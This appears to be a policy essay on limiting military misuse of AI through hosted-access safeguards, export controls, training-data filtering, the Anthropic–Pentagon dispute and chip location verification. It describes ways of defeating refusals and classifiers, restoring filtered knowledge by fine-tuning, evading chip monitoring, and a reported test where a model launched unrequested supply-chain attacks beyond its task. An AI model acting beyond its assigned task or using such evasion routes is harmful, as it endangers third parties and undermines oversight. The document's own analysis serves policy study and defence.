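A GPS receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites, so it needs to know each satellite's position and clock reading. Leick explains in *Letter from the Editor* that the operators falsified both by altering the broadcast orbit data and "dithering" the satellites' clocks, making them run slightly fast or slow. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a clock error of 300 nanoseconds makes a satellite seem about 90 metres nearer or farther than it is. Military receivers had keys that let them remove the errors.

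The armed forces first called this accuracy denial, but renamed it Selective Availability when civilian use grew in the late 1980s. According to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000), it made the position reported by a civilian receiver wander unpredictably by up to 100 metres, and occasionally more. That accuracy was good enough for a ship on the open sea but not for aiming a missile at a particular building.

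Civilian engineers found a way to cancel most of the error. They put a receiver at a known position, compared the signals it received with the ones it should have received, and broadcast the difference for other receivers in the area to subtract. This worked because a satellite's false clock reading was the same for every civilian receiver. The US Coast Guard itself broadcast these corrections for ships.

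*GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a US government briefing, puts the accuracy of corrected signals at 1 to 7 metres. According to Lopez, a reporter for FlightGlobal, the undegraded signal was accurate to 10 metres or better. Civilians with the right equipment could therefore match or beat the accuracy the policy was meant to withhold.

President Clinton ended the degradation of civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000. By then people were using more than 4 million GPS receivers, and the government expected the market to reach $8 billion that year, so the policy placed a growing burden on civilians even as its military benefit shrank. The armed forces had also shown that they could instead degrade the signal in one region without affecting the rest of the world, according to a White House release extracted by IATP. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the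 feature, according to its history page, *Selective Availability*.

The policy of degrading the civilian GPS signal failed because users could restore the missing accuracy with information from elsewhere, even though the United States owned every satellite. A customer of a hosted AI model can similarly try taking a refused question to another model, a textbook or a colleague. Degrading GPS in one region is more like closing a suspicious customer's account than making the model worse for everyone.

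### What stands between the customer and the model

A supplier of hosted access can use several layers of protection, each with a different weakness.

| Layer | What it does | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Establish who the customer is before granting access | A front company or a borrowed account |
| Refusals | Come from training the model not to give certain help | A false but plausible reason for asking |
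| Classifiers | Separate programs scan requests and answers and can block them | Harmful work that looks ordinary |
| Logs and account closure | Let the supplier study a pattern of requests and cut off the customer | Answers the customer already has |
| Terms of use | Forbid certain uses by contract | A supplier that can't see the breach |

The same request, such as a question about a dangerous virus, can be harmless from one customer and dangerous from another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The solution took into account who was sending the prompts.

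Identity also matters because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 request in 100,000 is part of an attack, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In 10 million requests, it will catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests will be part of an attack. If the supplier blocks every flagged request, it will frustrate many security researchers and biologists.

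The classifier's 5% miss rate also gives a persistent attacker a 64% chance of getting at least one request through in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent. If the supplier closes the account after two flagged requests, the chance falls to about 10%. This only helps if the attacker cannot open another account, so the classifier depends on the identity check.

A supplier can set tiers of access based on how much it trusts each customer, so that it doesn't have to restrict everyone equally. The public gets a version of the model that refuses most requests to attack software, while a security firm that has proved its identity gets more help. Proof of identity does not show whether the target's owner has agreed to the attack. The supplier can ask for evidence of permission, but a government hacking unit that buys access through a real security firm may be able to provide that evidence.

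Attackers can make misuse harder to notice by spreading the work over many small requests or by using another system for the part that would reveal their intent. Customers can also train another model on a hosted model's answers, which copies some of the hosted model's ability without the weights.

### One model with different safeguards for different customers

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. The company's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

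Mythos also shows why a supplier would not want to withhold such abilities from everyone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in May 2026 that the model was particularly good at finding and patching software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of his CNBC interviews.

OpenAI made a similar split within a single product. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under its own safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

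Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the victim will later install. The testers had not asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs.

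The test is good evidence that the model has a serious capability for OpenAI to withhold, but it does not show how well OpenAI withholds it, because the classifiers were off. Anthropic's judgement about Mythos also concerns what the model can do, and it comes from the company that sells it. Testing how well a supplier withholds a capability would require skilled attackers to spend weeks trying to get forbidden help from the version they could buy, with its safeguards on and the supplier free to close their accounts. The testers would also have to compare the results with what the same attackers could do using a downloaded model.

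The unrequested attacks raise a separate problem, since a trusted customer could set off an attack by accident. Identity checks would not prevent that.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A supplier loses all these layers of control when it releases a model's weights, because it cannot delete the copies people have downloaded. Chinese army researchers were able to build ChatBIT from Llama without Meta's cooperation.

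Hosted access therefore withholds a capability only until someone releases an open-weight model good enough for the same task. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) puts the usual lag at six to twelve months, citing studies from 2024. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it was about three months on average. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index with 58 points, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it placed ahead of the other leading open-weight models.

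A gap of about 12 points can't be converted directly into months, and none of these estimates is specific to cyber tasks. Open models could lag further behind on those tasks if the companies with the best closed models spend more on training them to work with software. But a hosted model's greater capability helps an attacker only with requests it doesn't refuse. If the public version of Astra refuses a request, a weaker open-weight model that answers it is more useful.

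Even a short delay gives companies with trusted access time to fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good model. A delay helps less with a capability such as summarising intercepted messages, because the other side cannot fix anything in the meantime.

### The American control on closed weights

In January 2025 the United States began to control model weights as well as chips, when the outgoing Biden administration's diffusion rule added ECCN 4E091 to the export control list. The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the European Union's threshold, and a cluster at the November 2026 limit for remote access would need more than ten years to perform that much computation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* estimates that the threshold was about double the compute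 used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the control was aimed at future models.

A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. An exception covered companies based in the United States or 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security standards. For everyone else, officials would have started from a presumption of denial. The rule would also have applied to weights that foreign companies produced on chips subject to American export controls.

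Officials exempted all open-weight models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that this followed the Bureau of Industry and Security's general policy on published software and technology. A closed model was also exempt if it was weaker than the best open one. This is sensible, because there is little point in withholding a model from a country whose citizens can download a better one. But the control therefore covered only closed models that were stronger than every open one. If a Chinese company had released a stronger open-weight model, some American closed models would have become exempt.

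The rule controlled a closed model built on an open one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or 25% of the total training compute, whichever was higher. If a company added 3 × 10^25 FLOP to an open model that had needed 12 × 10^25, a quarter of the new total would be 3.75 × 10^25, so the company could export the result without a licence. ChatBIT used an estimated 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a six-millionth of the 2.5 × 10^25 limit.

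The control never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed the entry for weights. According to The Vanguard USA, the November rule states that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced".

As a result, the United States restricts the chips that train a model more directly than the model itself. The January 2026 licences still set conditions on passing on weights, but only for Chinese cloud companies and their customers using the licensed chips. The gap may matter little for sales, since a company with a leading closed model has commercial reasons to keep its weights. It matters more for theft. An export licence requirement doesn't stop theft, but the diffusion rule would also have required foreign facilities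 to protect the weights they received.

### Leaving knowledge out of the weights

If developers could leave a dangerous capability out of a model, they could release the weights without releasing the capability. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach the model about biological threats.

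A simple program checked every document against a list of suspicious terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. The strict version of the filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the suspicious documents in a shorter final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

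The researchers then tested the models on facts that are harmless but related to dangerous biology. The standard test offers four answers to each question, and always picking the longest one scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent decline on other subjects.

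O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two H200s. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models trained on the full data and then given protective training. At six FLOP per weight per token, the attempt used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly three times the estimate for ChatBIT. This is a demanding test of resistance to an amateur attacker but not to a state, since the attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training.

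The filtered models had a more basic weakness. Filtering had removed facts from them, but they could still use those facts when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A second method, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But none of the models resisted an attack that combined further training with such a passage.

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. They estimated that it made learning about medicine roughly 7,000 times less compute-efficient for their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights. This is encouraging for developers who want to release weights, although that model is small by modern standards and medicine was only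 a stand-in for more dangerous subjects.

Filtering works best on capabilities that depend on specialised facts, which is one reason researchers have tested it on biology. It is much less useful against the military projects described earlier, because they do not need the model to contain military knowledge. An army that wants to recognise vehicles supplies its own photographs, and an intelligence agency supplies the messages it wants summarised. A developer would also have trouble removing the knowledge needed to attack software without making the model worse at finding bugs.

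Filtering could also be combined with hosted access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a supplier could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. A vaccine laboratory would use the model with the database, while the public would use the same model without it. The weights would not contain the database, so stealing them would not expose it.

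### When the customer is the supplier's own government

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest public test of whether a supplier can withhold military uses. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, whose terms allowed more than the commercial version's, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

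Anthropic had far less control over Claude Gov than over its ordinary service. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitoring program scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. Anthropic also could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The two prohibitions were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

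In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

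The Pentagon held that the government, not a private company, should decide which lawful uses of its tools are safe. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the local radio station WFMD. If so, the immediate disagreement was more about who would decide which uses to allow than about what the Pentagon would do.

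Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that armed forces face uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The concern is reasonable because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. Anthropic could reply that it had stated its two limits in advance and that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a changeover.

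On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March.

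The Pentagon used two laws, and courts have reached different results on them. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no sound basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law.

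The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk without needing to find that the company had bad motives. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and found it reasonable to fear that the company might train the model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

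The designation that survived lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but does not cover the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

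On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refuses to support. He described the company's terms as ruling out battlefield management and weapons development, a description that goes well beyond the two prohibitions in the court record. Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

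Anthropic kept its two conditions but lost much of its military business, and the Pentagon could still pursue the prohibited uses through other suppliers. Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Anthropic had Control over its own model but not over the Pentagon's alternatives, so Dependence was weak.

The dispute also suggests that a supplier's technical control can drive military customers away. Refusals and updates make hosted access easier to police than a downloaded model, but the appeals court accepted them as grounds for distrusting an American company. A foreign army would have more reason to worry, because Washington could order the company to cut off its access during a crisis. Open-weight models avoid that risk, and Norinco's vehicle already runs on them.

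## Detecting misuse of chips before it pays off

A company that hosts a model can close a suspicious account within minutes, but one that has sold or rented out chips has to find out what the customer is doing with them before the customer finishes.

### Two breakout times and what they leave out

US officials approved 75,000 AI chips for Alibaba. Suppose all of them are H200s in one cluster, working on a single training run at 40% of their rated speed, which is 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations a second per chip. The cluster would then perform about 3 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

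A customer who rents 750 H100s abroad stays just under the November 2026 limit. On the same assumptions, those chips perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is roughly a ninth of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI has not published its own figure.

To stop either run, the supplier has to notice it and respond before it ends (D + R must be less than B). Suppose the supplier notices on day 2 and needs 45 days to cut the customer off. The rented cluster stops on day 47, about halfway through the run, although the customer may keep the half-trained weights. The larger run ended eight days earlier, and American officials also have no lease to end in China.

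These figures cover training a large model from scratch, which many military projects don't need to do. An army might instead fine-tune an open-weight model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens of its own text. That would take 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, using the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. Ignoring memory limits, a single server with eight H100s could do it in about 37 hours, and the cluster of 75,000 H200s could do it in about 14 seconds.

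The supplier has even less time once training ends. The finished weights take up 140 gigabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy them in about two minutes, so ending the lease the next morning would be too late.

### What a supplier could check

Checks after delivery might establish where the chips are, how large a job they are running, or whether the job is military. The table lists the main methods for these checks. The readiness ratings are Ansari's, except the last, which comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

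| Means | What it could establish | Readiness | How a customer might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip, and where | Near-term | Swap serial numbers |
| Signal delay | How far a chip can be from a known server | Near-term, in software | Have another chip answer |
| Usage records | How many chip-hours a customer used | In use | Split the work among suppliers |
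| Workload classification | Whether a job is AI training | Usable with cooperative customers | Disguise the job |
| On-chip meter | How many FLOP a chip has performed | Needs research | Tamper with the chip |
| Attestation of the job | Which program or data the chip used | Needs research | Extract the chip's keys |
| On-chip licence | Nothing by itself, but it can cap further use | Needs research | Tamper with the chip |
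| Comparison with the customer's business | Whether the declared use is plausible | Fairly well established | Do military work alongside a real business |

Avellar and Grunewald found ten checks that officials could introduce within about a year: six for location, two for the identity of users and two for use. They rate three of the location checks as highly effective and the other seven checks as medium or lower. These ratings are their judgements, not test results, but the experiments so far are consistent with them.

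### Where the chips are

Most plans for checking where chips are begin with a registry of serial numbers and owners, because inspectors need to know which chips to look for. But owners supply the information in the registry, so someone still has to check it against the chips themselves.

Reading serial numbers at a data centre may not reveal that servers have been smuggled out. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment in the $2.5 billion smuggling case of March 2026 alleges that the smugglers prepared for inspection by putting dummy servers with copied labels in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment works, as well as reading its labels.

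Officials could instead ask an owner to send in particular chips at short notice. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If 2% of 75,000 chips had gone missing, a request for 150 chosen at random would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The owner would lose the use of only 0.2% of its chips. Data centres already replace chips that fail, about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s.

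Signal delay would allow checks without moving anything. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

A reply after 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles around them overlap. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a query over fibre from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 25 milliseconds to get a reply.

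A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because networks often take indirect routes and an owner can add delay on purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using each landmark's past measurements to estimate the chip's most likely location. This helps with ordinary network delays, but an owner can still distort the estimate by adding delay. An owner can also make a chip seem closer by using an unusually fast private line. For example, a radio link at nearly the speed of light would make a chip 150 kilometres away appear to be 100 kilometres away.

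Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the method on rented chips. For a machine in Sofia, 30 of 48 reference points gave usable measurements, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The test correctly accepted Sofia and ruled out nine false locations, but it also accepted Reykjavik. The paper reports that it ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, but those 11 include Sofia, so only 10 were false.

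Two other runs used many more landmarks from RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network. One placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre, using 168 landmarks after the researchers discarded one with an impossible reading. The other placed an older V100 within 270 kilometres, using 167. Both runs ruled out all 11 false locations. But none of the three runs tested the method against a host trying to cheat. Precision also depends on having a landmark nearby. The smallest circle for the V100 had a radius of 298 kilometres, and a circle of that size around Hanoi would include part of southern China.

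The supplier must also know which chip is replying, because an owner could move one chip to China and use another to reply in its place. Recent Nvidia chips can sign their replies with a secret key built in at the factory, but someone with the chip and a well-equipped laboratory might extract the key.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. A number called a seed changes the race, so an owner can't reuse an old answer. They ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 H200s. Using eight runs per chip and seed as a reference, they matched the others to the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence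 interval whose lower bound was 98.5%.

Even if accuracy stayed at 98.8% in a larger fleet, one round of checks on 75,000 chips would give about 900 wrong answers. Accuracy would probably be lower, because each chip would have far more near-matches. Timing is also a problem, because one run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise this risk and call their program a proof of concept.

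Location checks by signal delay are fairly close to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated them highly feasible but two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also report that Nvidia is developing a version of the method. The method can't track a chip in a crate or warehouse, where smugglers often divert chips, but a registered chip that never comes online would give officials a reason to ask about it.

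The method is most useful for chips that should not be in China at all. Alibaba's licensed H200s may lawfully be there, and the method locates a chip only to within a circle 44 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to tell Alibaba's data centre from a military one in the same city. It also wouldn't reveal an army unit using Alibaba's chips over a network.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring exporters to track chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and that in July the White House supported exploring location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

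According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced chips and to study further safeguards. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had already included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill.

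On 3 December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to keep the requirement in the final version of the defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text offers that choice, inventory monitoring could be much weaker, because an owner can falsify an inventory more easily than a signal delay.

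Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, a claim that guilty pleas since then have made untenable. An industry group that included Nvidia also argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Researchers had already demonstrated a basic version on H100s, but the criticism was fair for tracking at scale.

Nvidia itself has since weakened the objection. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had previously been optional. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs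 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

The new requirement has gaps even if neoclouds comply. It does not apply to a retailer that buys chips for its own use. The software can collect data from H200s, which the January rule allows into China, but Nvidia offers signed confirmation of a chip's identity only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

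Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there already faced a new layer of checks because of the November export rule. He was still willing to adopt the software if it helped them get approval.

### How large a job is

Cloud companies already count the chip-hours they sell. At 40% of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H200-hours, too many for a supplier to overlook. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's code. But if a customer split the work evenly among ten companies, each would see only 7 million hours, so the companies would have to share their records.

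An organisation that owns its chips generates no invoices for computing time, but it still needs electricity. The chips in a cluster of 75,000 H200s can draw about 52 megawatts at full load, excluding cooling. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. An electricity company could easily notice the H200 cluster, but high power use alone would not show that it was training AI, because a climate simulation can also use a lot of power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often someone relying only on power readings would mistake other work for AI training.

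Workload classification uses more detailed signals, such as network traffic and how busy the chip's arithmetic units and memory are. Ansari cites a 95% accuracy rate for classifiers that identify AI training across ten types of model. If the error rate were the same for training and non-training jobs, such a classifier would wrongly flag 500 of every 10,000 non-training jobs. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested a classifier against customers who try to disguise their work, for instance by adding pauses or pointless calculations.

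A meter on the chip could count operations directly. The H100 already has counters for FLOP and memory use, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner might alter their readings through the chip's built-in software. A more secure design would put a separate processor inside a sealed case to monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip. The processor could erase its secret keys if someone opened the case. Ansari finds no working prototype of this kind of metering and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take another four years for enough chips to have it.

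Even a good meter would miss small jobs. The 75,000 H200s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a 1% error is 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for about 60 fine-tuning jobs like the army's. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large reprocessing plants, where the measurement error can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. But they can concentrate on those plants, whereas the army's job would also fit on one server elsewhere.

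### Limits and licences built into the chip

A chip that enforced its own limit would shorten the response time, because officials would not have to end a lease or seize hardware. In one design, the chip starts with a computing allowance that it uses up as it works. The issuing authority can renew the allowance with a signed digital licence. Without a renewal, the chip stops or, in another version, slows to 1% of its normal speed.

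Ansari describes a proposal to spread 10,000 small licence-checking circuits across the chip, so that disabling one would not unlock the rest of the chip. Each circuit would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a percent. Protecting the circuits from an owner who has the chip in a laboratory for years would be harder than fitting them on it.

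Other proposals would let a chip communicate quickly only with an approved group of chips, to prevent owners from building large clusters. No such chip exists yet, and training methods that need less communication may make the limit less useful. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. A limit on cluster size would also not affect the army's single server.

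Nvidia opposes remote shutdown, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers, but the risk is real. If one key could stop every H200 in a country's hospitals and banks, thieves and hostile governments would try to get it. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk but slow the response.

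This objection applies less to location checks. A chip can answer a landmark without letting the landmark shut it down, and the main provisions of the Chip Security Act that Asianet Newsable lists do not require a kill switch. But without one, officials who learned that a chip had moved would need another way to respond.

### Whether the job is military

In 2021 Nvidia tried to sell its new graphics cards while withholding one use of them. It wanted the cards to go to gamers rather than cryptocurrency miners, so it added a limiter that slowed them down when they were mining, but the limiter failed.

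Cryptocurrency mining should have been one of the easier uses to recognise, because miners of a given currency repeat the same known calculation. Military AI has no such calculation, so even a classifier that identified AI training perfectly would label the retailer's ranking model and its vehicle detector the same way.

Exporters can also check the customer by comparing the declared use with company records. An order for 5,000 H200s from a small furniture shop would rightly raise suspicion. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, and the online retailer would pass it because its ranking business is real. They give a medium rating to audits of how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer, which would help find hidden users but would not show what a known user was doing.

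Attestation could in principle reveal more. Some chips have a sealed area where a program can run and the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip then signs a statement about what ran there. A retailer might use this to prove that a training run used only certain files, without giving the supplier those files. Ansari reports that the available systems suited small tasks on a single chip but not training runs across hundreds or thousands of chips.

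The statement would usually identify each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. The hash shows whether someone has changed a file since declaring it, but not whether the file contains a handbag or an armoured vehicle. A list of forbidden hashes would not help much, because changing a single pixel gives a picture a new hash. Someone, or a program that both sides trusted, would have to examine the pictures.

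A supplier can detect misuse if the customer agrees to checks and the data is obviously military. But if the customer did the military fine-tuning elsewhere, the supplier's records would accurately show only a civilian job.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

More intrusive checks might answer some of these questions, but the owner of the chips has to accept them. The access needed to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off, which Vaynman and Volpe examined for particular technologies, explains why arms control is so rare.

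In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) illustrates the trade-off with the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

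If n is the smallest number of inspections one side will accept as proof and t is the largest number the other will tolerate, the two sides can agree only if n is no greater than t. In 1963, n was 7 and t was 3. Better instruments should reduce n, but Daley argues that they can also reduce t, because an inspector with better tools learns more secrets from each visit. If n hypothetically fell to 5 and t to 0, the gap would grow from four inspections to five.

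He applies this to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size. A rival could combine a seemingly harmless record of chip use with satellite pictures, power readings and job advertisements to work out how often a laboratory trains new models or how reliable its computers are. It could also keep the data and analyse it later with better AI. A government that feared this would provide less data, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents in the other country could then use that doubt to demand even more access.

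Daley's examples do not establish how often better monitoring has this effect. The test ban talks show that two governments can disagree about inspections, but not that better instruments widened the disagreement. Better monitoring helped the early missile treaties because satellites could replace inspectors. His argument is more convincing for AI because one data centre may hold commercial, scientific and military work, and satellite images show only the building.

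A chip supplier can demand more than a treaty partner can, but a Chinese company that had to send detailed usage data to Nvidia or the US government would still have the concerns Daley describes.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, by Baker, is more hopeful. The strongest nuclear monitoring systems have had no known major failures, although weaker early versions missed secret sites. States also disclosed a surprising amount. Almost all of them revealed where their nuclear energy plants were, and the two superpowers told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker argues that AI monitoring could become similarly manageable if researchers develop ways to check chips without revealing a company's data or software.

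In one such method, the developer would save copies of the weights during training, along with a record of which data came next. The developer would at first give the inspector only hashes of these. Later, the inspector would pick a stretch of the run, and a computer that both sides trusted would repeat it from one saved copy to check whether the result matched the next. The inspector would learn whether the record was accurate without taking away the weights or the data. Ansari classes this method as needing more research.

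Daley accepts that such a method could limit what the inspector learns from the check itself. He wants the inspected side to be able to verify that limit, a property he calls filterability, but he considers it unproven against a determined state. No method can limit what spies learn elsewhere. He also stresses timing, because the other side gets no warning if it discovers a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model. The checks would therefore have to take place during training, with the response agreed in advance.

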